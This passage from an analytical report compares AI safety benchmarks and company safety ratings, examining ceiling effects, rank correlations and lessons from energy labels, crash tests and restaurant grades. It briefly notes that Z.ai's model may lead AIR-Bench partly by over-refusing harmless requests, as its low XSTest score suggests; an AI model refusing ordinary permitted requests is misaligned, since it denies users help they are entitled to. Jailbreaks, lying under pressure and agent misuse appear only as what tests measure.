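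| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Scores on HELM Safety are the closest to the maximum, which is 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and suggested that leading models were converging on a "safety ceiling" where the tests may be too coarse to separate them. In the 2026 scores, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud fit this description, but the other five still have room to improve.

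The individual tests differ much more in how close they are to their limits:

| Test | Worst score | Best score | Models within a tenth of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (HELM) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 7 of 8 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (HELM) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 7 of 8 |
| XSTest (HELM) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 6 of 8 |
| HarmBench (HELM) | 0.47 | 0.99 | 4 of 8 |
| BBQ (HELM) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 8 |
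| AIR-Bench average | 0.40 | 0.94 | 2 of 8 |
| MASK (CAIS, lower is better) | 58.6 | 9.9 | 1 of 8 |
| Agent Red Teaming (CAIS, lower is better) | 90.9 | 41.5 | 0 of 7 |

SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam add little to a comparison of these models. HarmBench, MASK and Agent Red Teaming still separate them well. HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure, and Agent Red Teaming measures whether attackers can misuse a model that acts on a user's behalf.

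A small gap near the top of a scale can matter. On HarmBench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94. If the score is roughly the share of attacks a model resists, Claude failed about six times as often. The failure rate is more useful than the score to a company worried about how many harmful answers its customers will see.

Some of the spread in HELM Safety scores is probably an artefact. BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions, and the scoring software requires an exact match. Gemini scored 0.00 and Mistral's model 0.14, but random guessing among the three options would give about 0.33. The models most likely gave their answers in a format the software didn't accept. Gemini's published average of 0.87 leaves out its zero. Including it would lower the average to 0.70, putting Gemini just ahead of Mistral's model instead of level with Grok.

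Gemini's published AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than its scores in all four of the benchmark's categories, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. Either the average or one of the category scores must also be wrong.

AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, enough to detect much smaller differences between models than a panel of experts could. If the prompts were independent, a gap of 0.013 between two models scoring around 0.86 would be distinguishable from chance. But the benchmark only counts refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Z.ai's model came first with 0.94 and also had by far the lowest score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. Some of its lead on AIR-Bench may come from refusing too much.

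Unlike on HELM Safety, no model scores near the maximum on TrustLLM, but seven of the eight scored between 0.57 and 0.62. These averages hide larger differences within categories. GPT-5.5 and Gemini, for example, are 0.01 apart overall, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.13 higher on privacy and 0.08 higher on truthfulness, while Gemini scored 0.10 higher on fairness and 0.07 higher on safety.

The CAIS set spreads the models out most evenly. The Future of Life Institute notes that scores on these tests have a low correlation with general ability, so a company can't expect them to improve just because its models become more capable. Still, the test of whether models refuse dangerous questions about viruses has a floor effect. Five of the eight models score between 98 and 100, which appears to mean that they refused almost none of the questions. Alibaba Cloud's average also looks better than it should,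 because its model has no result for Agent Red Teaming. If its model had done as well on that test as Z.ai's, its average would be 59.6 instead of 56.3, and it would rank below Google DeepMind.

Harder tests can reveal some of the differences between models that ceiling effects hide. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, grades models on a five-level scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Stanford HAI reports that most models were "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use. When testers tried to jailbreak them, nearly every score dropped, some by a full level or more. MLCommons identified the models in that trial only by number, so nobody can yet use the results to compare companies.

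### When most firms have a policy

The trend seen among the Seoul signatories is further advanced among businesses in general. Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed business leaders across many industries and regions, though not in China, about responsible AI, which covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. A rating based only on whether a business had a policy would have distinguished between about 37% of pairs of businesses in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

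The survey also measured how far businesses had put their practices into effect, on a scale from 1 to 4. At level 2 a business is still integrating its practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. Almost nine in ten businesses had a policy, but the average score was 2.3 in 2025, up from 2.0 the year before.

The published regional averages on this scale all fall between 2.2 and 2.5, well below the maximum. They are based on leaders' assessments of their own businesses, and because they are averages, they don't show whether individual firms' scores are bunched together. Self-assessed scores don't always rise, however. The share of organisations that called their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% to 18% in the same period.

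## How far the ratings agree on who does better

A gap that is too small to trust in one rating is easier to believe if other ratings put the companies in the same order. Five companies appear in the December 2025 AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and the 2025 Transparency Index. Their ranks among the five are:

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
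| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Anthropic is the only company with the same rank in all three.

### Rank correlations with five companies

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

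Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of companies. Google DeepMind's and xAI's ranks each differ by one between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, and Meta's differ by two. The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 match the AI Safety Index at least this well, so a random order would do so 12% of the time. That is above the conventional 5% limit for ruling out chance.

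SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. If those two swapped places, the correlation would rise to 0.9, which a random order would reach only 4% of the time. Whether the two ratings agree better than chance therefore depends on a single percentage point. Only identical orders would pass a stricter test that also counts strong disagreement as surprising.

The AI Safety Index also has a near tie, with xAI 0.07 points ahead of Meta. Swapping those two would also raise the correlation to 0.9, and both swaps together would make the two rankings identical. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute placed Meta ahead of xAI, so its newer ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with SaferAI's.

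Some pairs of ratings have more companies in common:

| Ratings compared | The five companies | All companies in both |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (December) and SaferAI | 0.7 | 0.7 (5 companies) |
| AI Safety Index (December) and Transparency Index | 0.8 | 0.71 (7 companies) |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 0.7 | 0.54 (6 companies) |

The 0.71 is better evidence of agreement than the 0.8 because it covers seven companies and is just significant at the 5% level, while the 0.8 covers five and isn't.

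The correlation with SaferAI for the five companies rises from 0.7 to 0.8 when only the Transparency Index's 22 safety indicators are counted. The full index is an unreliable guide to lasting differences. It has covered four of these companies since 2023, when their order was Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic. By 2025 that order had completely reversed. Wan and colleagues had replaced most of the indicators by then, so the companies' own changes may explain only part of the reversal.

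The three ratings together give stronger evidence of agreement than any two of them. All three agree on the order of seven of the ten pairs of companies, while three random rankings would agree on 2.5 pairs on average. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.82. Three random rankings would score that high less than 5% of the time.

### Why a narrow range lowers a correlation

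Two ratings can correlate weakly because the companies they cover are alike. The raters' errors stay the same size while the real differences shrink, so errors determine more of the order. Statisticians call this range restriction. If two ratings have a correlation of ρ across a wide group of companies, the expected correlation in a narrower group is

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

where u is the standard deviation of one rating in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation in the wide one. If ρ is 0.8, halving the spread lowers the correlation to 0.55, and quartering it lowers the correlation to 0.32.

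Eight companies appear in both the July 2026 AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and the rank correlation between their scores is 0.79. The correlation falls to 0.2 when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are excluded. The other five companies' scores on the AI Safety Index have 44% of the spread of all eight, and the formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of about 0.5 for a spread that narrow. Five companies are too few to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5, but range restriction could account for much of the drop.

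An analyst can also run the formula backwards to estimate what the correlation would be in a wider group. This would be unsafe for the 0.7 correlation between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, because nobody knows how wide the wider group should be. The estimate would be 0.89 for a group with twice the spread and 0.97 for one with four times the spread. The five companies' SaferAI scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the same as for all twelve companies SaferAI rated. Their AI Safety Index scores are about as spread out as those of all eight companies in the December edition. The published scores therefore justify no correction.

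The correction also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the small sample. A rough 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 among five companies runs from −0.5 to 0.98. If the correction assumes twice the spread, the interval becomes −0.7 to 0.99, which is no more informative.

Low scores alone are not a sign of range restriction. If a strict rubric halved every company's score, the correlations would not change.

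### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Some companies in one agency's top tenth were below average in other agencies' ratings.

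The researchers divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | What differs between raters | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The subjects they cover, such as whether lobbying counts | 38% |
| Measurement | How they assess the same subject, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
| Weight | How much each subject counts towards the total | 6% |

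The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. Only ten categories had indicators from all six agencies, and the agencies sometimes disagreed even about facts in public records.

The split depends partly on how broad the categories are. Berg and colleagues point out that if they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. They got similar results with a second set of categories that investors and regulators helped develop.

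There are too few AI developers to calculate such percentages for safety ratings, but the same three questions help to explain particular disagreements.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the AI Safety Index also put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that they score only written frameworks, while the other raters count safety research and model cards.

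In Stein-Perlman's July 2025 table for AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 21% overall. It led Meta by 29% to 1% on testing models for dangerous capabilities and by 56% to 28% on supporting safety research. After weighting, these two categories account for about 70% of the gap between the two companies' overall scores.

Stein-Perlman calls his AI Lab Watch weights "largely judgment calls", but Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven categories, so no set of weights could have put Meta ahead. Weights matter more in SaferAI's ratings, where the two companies nearly tie. Meta leads in three of the four dimensions, and Google DeepMind leads by seven points in the fourth, risk treatment. Raising risk treatment's share of the total from 25% to about 35% would put Google DeepMind ahead.

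Different scope does not explain well why SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index disagree. The Index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's own indicators, yet in December 2025 its reviewers gave Google DeepMind 2.45 and Meta 1.62 in that domain. The gap of 0.83 is nearly as large as the overall gap of 0.98. The five companies' rank correlation with SaferAI in this domain is 0.9, and only Meta and Google DeepMind are in a different order.

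Most of the remaining disagreement comes from measurement. SaferAI's graders credited Meta for describing how catastrophes might unfold and how it would monitor released models. They marked Google DeepMind down for vague wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers. They acknowledged Meta's clearer risk models but thought it covered too few risks and left unclear who could halt development. SaferAI also noticed Google DeepMind's broad coverage. The two groups saw many of the same strengths and weaknesses but valued them differently. Because the institute's reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, nobody outside the panel can separate differences in measurement from differences in weight here.

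A halo effect may have added to the gap. Berg and colleagues found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others, which accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. The institute's reviewers had also seen evidence about Google DeepMind's testing, where it scored 1.5 points higher than Meta, and this could have made its framework look more credible.

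The gap between the panel's grades for the two frameworks has changed over time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks a D+ each. In December, after Google DeepMind had revised its framework, its grade rose to a C+ while Meta's stayed at D+. By July 2026, Meta had published a fuller framework, and the grades were a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta. Because these grades are closer together, SaferAI's near tie now looks less unusual than it did in December.

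Companies that want to improve their scores get inconsistent guidance from these ratings. Meta could raise its AI Lab Watch score a lot by publishing thorough tests of its models, but doing so would not raise its SaferAI score.

### Shared evidence

These ratings are not independent, which makes their agreement less convincing. The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and for existential safety it draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research by companies. All the raters also rely heavily on what the companies publish, so clear writing could raise a company's score in every rating.

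Errors that two raters share raise the correlation between their ratings, just as real differences between companies do. If the real differences, the shared errors, and each rater's own errors all had the same variance, the correlation would be 0.67, and half of it would come from the shared errors. Without shared errors, it would be 0.5.

The borrowed material doesn't explain the order of the five companies in the AI Safety Index. Without the safety frameworks and existential safety domains, the December scores are 3.04 for Anthropic, 2.58 for OpenAI, 2.22 for Google DeepMind, 1.28 for xAI and 1.16 for Meta. The order is the same, so the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.7. Leaving out these domains can't remove errors that come from the companies' own documents.

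Raters could get higher correlations by adopting a common rubric, but they would also share its mistakes. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising sustainability ratings for a similar reason. They argue that standardisation would make an imperfect measure permanent, and that companies could manipulate it and researchers would have less reason to improve it. They also found that the existing ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns.

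### The leaders and the rest

The case for a leading group is fairly strong. The July 2026 AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other five companies that both rate. Two random rankings of eight companies would have the same top three only 1.8% of the time. AI Lab Watch also has Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top. SaferAI puts Anthropic and OpenAI at least 12 points ahead of the other three companies in the first table, but it puts Google DeepMind just behind Meta.

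The order within the leading group is less certain. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in all four ratings, but by only one point on SaferAI's scale, and OpenAI did better on the Transparency Index's safety indicators. Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI on AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index and behind it on the other two.

The ratings support very few comparisons among the developers below the leaders. DeepSeek is eighth of nine in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, yet it scored higher than Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI on transparency. xAI was ahead of Meta in both 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index but behind it in July 2026, and the other three ratings also put Meta ahead, which is some evidence that Meta now does better than xAI. There is even less evidence for comparing the Chinese companies and Mistral, because SaferAI does not rate them.

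## What other industries did when their ratings bunched

Public ratings of fridges, cars, restaurants and freelance workers have bunched, usually near the top. The organisations that run them have tried moving the grade boundaries, adding harder tests, grading on a curve and rewording the scale. How well these remedies worked depended largely on whether scores had risen because products had improved or because raters had become more lenient.

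### The EU energy label

Since the 1990s, household appliances sold in the EU have carried a label with an energy class, originally from A (most efficient) to G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A. According to the European Commission, about two thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were class A, and by 2017 more than 90% were A+ or better. Since 2012, A+ had been the lowest class in which manufacturers could legally launch a new fridge, but a shopper could easily take it for an excellent grade.

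Most of this crowding reflected real progress. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* attributes it to manufacturers developing more efficient products and dropping less efficient ones, partly because of separate laws on minimum efficiency. The regulation doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Minimum standards would have pushed sales into the top classes even if shoppers had ignored the labels.

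The extra classes also seem to have made the label less persuasive. In a 2012 experiment by Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen, German consumers choosing between televisions gave energy efficiency less weight when the scale had the added plus classes than when it ran from A to G. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect in shops may be different.

As Wilson (2017), in *Framework for energy efficiency labelling*, explains, the Commission proposed in 2015 to restore the A–G scale and create a mechanism for rescaling it in future. The first new labels appeared in shops in March 2021, on products including fridges, washing machines and televisions. The regulation sets these rules for later changes:

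| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| When must the Commission review a label? | When 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B, and further technical progress is likely |
| How long can the review take? | Up to 36 months |
| Where do products start on a new scale? | None in class A, or none in A and B if the technology is developing quickly |
| How long should the scale last? | At least 10 years before most models are expected to reach class A |

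The triggers are based on units sold, so an efficient but expensive model that few people buy has little effect on them. If a label hasn't met either trigger after eight years, the Commission has to investigate, because a label that works should move sales towards the top of the scale.

The regulation also covers the bottom of the scale and the size of the steps. The EU can label a type of product only if comparable models differ significantly in performance, and each step should bring a significant saving. If seven such steps are impossible, the label can have fewer. Lawmakers postponed the change for heating products because the old scale still separated conventional fossil-fuel heaters, which could reach only class A, from renewable systems in the plus classes.

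Rescaling lowered the grades of appliances that had not changed, so a fridge could go from A+++ to C. Most labels also show how much energy the appliance uses, which helps buyers compare old and new models, although some products needed new tests as well as new classes. To limit confusion, the regulation gave shops 14 working days to replace the labels on display.

Many washing machines reached the new class A within a few years, but few fridges have. Some sellers now advertise washing machines as "A -20%" or "A -40%", labels that serve the same purpose as the old plus signs. The new scale gave both industries room to improve, but expecting it to last ten years was too optimistic for washing machines.

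### Crash-test stars

Crash-test programmes have raised their standards many times. By the late 2000s, nearly every new model in the US government's programme earned four or five stars in the frontal crash test. For the 2011 model year, the government added a side collision with a pole, used a dummy the size of a small woman in some tests, and counted more kinds of injury. It told buyers not to compare the new stars with the old ones.

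Euro NCAP, which rates cars for European buyers, revises its requirements every few years, so a star rating means little without its date. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult occupants in 2005 and zero stars overall in 2017, although its design was largely the same. By then, Euro NCAP combined several kinds of protection in one rating, including driver-assistance technology, for which the Punto scored 0%. The Renault Zoe also fell from five stars in 2013 to zero in 2021, but Renault had replaced a side airbag with a less protective one. Readers can't tell from the stars alone how much of either fall was due to the car.

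The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, has often added new tests while keeping the old ones. In 2012 it added a crash test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Of the first eleven cars it tested this way, all mid-size luxury or near-luxury models, only three did well. Buyers could still use the older tests to compare new cars with earlier ones.

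Some carmakers then improved only what the institute tested. The barrier struck the driver's side, so in 2016 the institute crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with top driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned the top rating on the passenger side too. A good score on the original test reflected real protection for the driver but was a poor guide to protection for the passenger. The institute started rating passenger-side protection in 2017.

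### Restaurant grades in San Diego and New York

Many American cities require restaurants to display a hygiene grade by the door. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) compared San Diego, which had used grades since 1947, with New York, which introduced them in 2010. In San Diego, inspectors deduct points from 100, and a restaurant needs 90 for an A. In New York, they add points for violations, and a restaurant needs fewer than 14 for an A.

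| | San Diego | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants with an A | 99.9% | About 61% of those inspected each month |
| Variation in the next inspection score that the previous score explains | About 25% | Less than 2% |

In San Diego, 8 of the 8,941 graded restaurants had a B and none had a C. Inspectors gave 703 establishments exactly 90 points, the minimum for an A, and gave only two an 89. Some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough for an A. Those that fell short could pay for a new inspection, but Ho found that far too few did to explain the gap. Inspectors also had discretion over which violations to cite and often over how many points to deduct. One told a reporter in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but said, "I usually warn somebody at that point."

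San Diego's scores were still informative even though its grades were not. Restaurants that had scored below 95 had a 47% chance of reaching 95 at the next inspection, compared with 80% for those that had scored 95 or more. A grade boundary at 95 would have been useful to diners, though perhaps not for long, because inspectors who were reluctant to give an 89 might have become equally reluctant to give a 94.

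New York had the opposite problem, with grades that were well spread out but predicted very little. A restaurant that scored in the A range at one initial inspection had a 37% chance of scoring in the A range at the next, compared with 20% for a restaurant that scored in the C range. Per Se, a restaurant with three Michelin stars, got 23 points, then 8 on reinspection, then 41 at the next initial inspection.

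Ho argues that New York's scores were inconsistent because its rubric was too complicated for inspectors to apply uniformly. Many violations had four or five levels of severity. A restaurant received 8 violation points for two hot dishes below the required temperature and 9 for three. Before grading began, a city audit found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others 50. San Diego's simpler list of violations may be why its scores were more consistent, but New York's system was also newer, and its restaurants may have changed more between inspections.

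Letter grades then caused scores to bunch in New York too. Before 2010, slightly more inspections ended with 14 points than with 13. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 points, the most allowed for an A, and 1,416 with 14. Restaurants that missed an A got a second inspection about a month later, and those that missed it again could display a "grade pending" card until a hearing. Ho found no clear reduction in foodborne illness, and found that grading had shifted inspectors' time from the riskiest restaurants to settling the grades of safer ones.

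*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* finds more benefit, concluding that New York's grades led restaurants to comply better with food safety rules. That can be true even if the grades predict poorly, since a restaurant that fears a bad grade may clean up even when inspectors grade erratically.

The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades improve health is disputed even for Los Angeles, long their best-known success. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness there by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the result disappeared with better data and methods. In a reply of the same name, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but acknowledged that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. If illness fell similarly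 in neighbouring counties, either the grades had effects well beyond Los Angeles or something else caused the decline. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) continued the debate in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. There is therefore better evidence that hygiene grades change inspection scores than that they prevent illness.

### Seattle's grading on a curve

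King County, which includes Seattle, tried a relative scale in 2017. It averaged up to four inspections for each restaurant and compared the result with those of other restaurants in the same ZIP code or area. Public Health - Seattle & King County said this helped compensate for differences between inspectors. About 55% of restaurants were rated "Excellent", 36% "Good" and 8% "Okay". The fourth rating, "Needs to Improve", depended on closures and repeat inspections rather than on comparison with other restaurants.

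*Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) found that ranking restaurants within inspectors' areas made the ratings less sensitive to each inspector's strictness and better at predicting later results. Elias ran King County's food safety programme, according to KUOW's *Emojis show food safety ratings in King County*, so the study was not fully independent of the system it assessed.

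The curve was hard to defend to the public. Each of the county's 87 ZIP codes had its own curve, and KIRO 7, a local television station, found a restaurant that would have received a different rating with the same score in the next ZIP code. If restaurants are cleaner in some areas than in others, a curve can also remove that difference along with the differences between inspectors.

The county now uses fixed boundaries, according to King County's *Food safety rating system*. A restaurant that cooks from scratch needs an average of 3.75 points or less for "Excellent" and 16.25 or less for "Good". The county still averages several inspections and has inspectors work side by side to become more consistent. Fixed boundaries make the standard the same everywhere, but a strict inspector can again lower a whole neighbourhood's ratings.

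### Why marketplace ratings drift upwards

Online ratings can rise for years without any change to the scale. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a website where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% between 2007 and 2016. Average ratings also rose in four other online marketplaces, including one for short-term home rentals.

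Better work could explain some of this, so the researchers also used the text of reviews to gauge how satisfied employers were. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. Average ratings rose from 3.96 stars to 4.86, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the text of the later reviews, so about two thirds of the rise was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

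The site had also begun asking employers for private feedback, which freelancers and other employers couldn't see. Over nine months, average private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% publicly gave more than four stars.

Filippas and colleagues explain this with a model in which a bad rating hurts the rater as well. Suppose a bad rating lowers a freelancer's future pay by Δw, the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, through guilt or fear of complaints, and being honest is worth b to the employer. A dissatisfied employer then gives a good rating if

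cΔw ≥ b

The loss Δw from a bad rating depends on how honestly other employers rate. Suppose half of freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%, and a successful job is worth 1. If every dissatisfied employer is honest, a bad rating lowers a freelancer's expected pay by 0.36 compared with a good one. If almost none are honest, the loss is only 0.18, because failed jobs get good ratings too. The pressure to be generous therefore weakens as ratings inflate, and the market stabilizes with many undeserved good ratings.

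The researchers also argue that rating inflation leads to more inflation, because four stars looks worse when nearly everyone else has five. That seems plausible, but they can't show it with their model because it has only two possible ratings.

A change in March 2015 tested the model. The site started publishing freelancers' average private scores, updating them only after every five new ratings so that no one could tell who had given which rating. The scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of written reviews barely changed. Retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because the ratings were still nearly anonymous. Employers seem to have been reluctant to harm freelancers' prospects, although freelancers who knew that the scores now mattered may also have pressured some employers.

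Rewording the scale can help. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, Garg and Johari (2018) ran a randomised trial on a freelancing site where employers had given 80% of freelancers five stars, according to Stanford Engineering. They tried verbal scales, some running from "terrible" up to "phenomenal" and "best possible!". The verbal scales reduced the inflation and made the ratings more informative. Employers who would give any competent freelancer five stars may hesitate to call one the best possible.

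These gains may not last, because employers could come to use "phenomenal" as they now use five stars. Filippas and colleagues expect a higher ceiling to help only temporarily. They mention quotas as a lasting remedy. US Army officers, for example, can rate no more than half of the officers under them as "most qualified". But a quota forces raters to make distinctions even when everyone is equally good.

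### Where AI developers differ

The model of reputation inflation suggests that AI safety ratings should drift upwards less than freelancers' do. Filippas and colleagues expect institutional ratings, such as health inspections, to inflate less because the raters have little to lose by being honest. San Diego's grades are a counterexample, perhaps because inspectors have to face the owner. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers don't have to face anyone, since their individual grades are confidential. The Transparency Index's researchers discuss provisional scores with companies, so they may feel more pressure to be generous.

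Some methods that worked in other industries won't work with so few AI developers. Ho could detect generous scoring by comparing 703 restaurants with two. If two of nine AI developers score just above a grade boundary, that could easily be chance. King County could adjust for strictness because 45 inspectors rated more than 6,900 restaurants, about 150 each. Safety reviewers need that adjustment less within an edition if they all grade the same companies, but they need it when the panel changes.

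AI raters also can't fully retest a company's past practices. A laboratory can measure a ten-year-old fridge again, and Euro NCAP could crash a 2005 design in 2017. A rater can rescore an old safety framework but can't observe how a company made decisions two years ago. When the Transparency Index became stricter in 2025 and replaced most of its indicators, it had no single measure comparable to a fridge's annual electricity use to connect the old scores to the new ones.

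Most of these industries were trying to make room at the top of a scale, but the strict AI ratings already have plenty of room there. Emptying the top class wouldn't separate the companies with Fs, and a higher standard would probably give more companies Fs. The EU can leave the bottom of its energy scale unchanged because minimum standards remove the worst appliances from sale, and the label then shows their classes in grey. A safety rater can't remove an AI developer from the market, so its scale still has to cover the weakest companies.

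AI developers' practices also change much faster than the products rated on these scales. The EU aims for a scale to last ten years and allows three years for a review. In three years, the Future of Life Institute would publish about six editions of its index, and xAI lost almost half its overall score between two consecutive editions. A rater that waited as long as the EU to adjust its scale would be fitting it to companies that had since changed, but changing the scale for every edition would make it impossible to measure progress.

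## Rubric changes that could separate developers

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI both grade companies against fixed standards, yet most of their scores cluster near the bottom. Fixed standards give scores a stable meaning, but they separate companies only if some of the scale's levels fall within the range of the companies' current practices.

An absolute standard may or may not separate developers, as two indicators from the July 2026 AI Safety Index show. The first measures whether independent experts check a company's own safety evaluations. The Future of Life Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, so this indicator separates none of the 36 possible pairs. The second measures whether outsiders test a model before its release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta arranged such tests, and the institute found none for the other five, so a yes-or-no score separates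 20 pairs.

The institute's scale for risk assessment is more concrete than it was in July 2025, when each letter stood for a degree of confidence. In the July 2026 version, a B allows for "limited external review", a C for "little external input" and a D for none. Reviewers still have to decide how "limited" differs from "little". If external review means an independent check of a company's evaluations, no company had any, which would suggest a D at best. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Reviewers may have counted outside testing as review or let other strengths make up for its absence, since each letter also covers the validity of the tests and the control of serious harms.

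### A rubric with six tiers

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, tries to define each grade in words. Its seven criteria are credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. The criteria have 21 indicators in total, such as whether a framework includes safety margins and whether third parties audit how the company carries it out. Graders use the indicators as prompts and give one letter grade per criterion.

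Each letter combines three judgements, here in shortened form:

| Tier | Meets the criterion | Room for improvement | Effort, given the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully | Marginal | Clearly enough |
| B | Mostly | Minor | Apparently enough |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable | Just short |
| D | Partially | Major | Not enough |
| E | Minimally | Significant weaknesses | Clearly not enough |
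| F | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from enough |

Two careful raters could easily disagree about Anthropic's grade for external scrutiny. In its framework, Anthropic promises outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The rubric's summary describes the criterion as whether third parties scrutinise the framework, while its full definition describes it as whether the framework contains commitments to such scrutiny. A rater who followed the definition might give a B or a C, and one who followed the summary might give a D or an E. Even if both used the same version, they would have to decide whether the remaining gaps were "notable" or "major".

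The third judgement adds another source of disagreement, because a rater who thought a small developer's models less dangerous than a large developer's could give the small developer a higher grade for the same document. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the middle tiers may be hard to tell apart, and encourage others to produce indicators that are easier to assess.

They also advise against a single overall grade, and their sample grades for five invented frameworks support this. With A worth 5 points and F worth 0, four of the five would average between 1.1 and 1.7. The second and third would be only 0.14 points apart, although one has a B for external scrutiny and the other a D. An average would also reward a framework that commits a company to very little, because such a framework is easy to follow and should do well on feasibility.

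One suggestion for raters who want a total anyway is to multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. Multiplying penalises a framework that is very weak in one area. But the weights would not affect the ranking, because together they multiply every company's total by the same number. They would have to be exponents to change the ranking. A zero in any category would also make the total zero, which would create a new floor effect.

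Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply the rubric, including a survey and a Delphi study. The survey is the cheapest, and would preferably include more than 20 independent experts. In a Delphi study, experts grade the frameworks, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades. The discussion can correct misreadings, but participants may defer to prominent colleagues. If they converge on a D for several companies, the average grades also lose the small differences between those companies that can remain when experts set the cut-offs between grades in different places.

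Of the three, only an audit gives graders confidential documents and interviews with staff, so it is the best option when companies look alike because outsiders see too little. It takes longer, costs more and depends on the company's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for such outside assessments. Raters could use a similar scale to show how strong the evidence behind each grade is.

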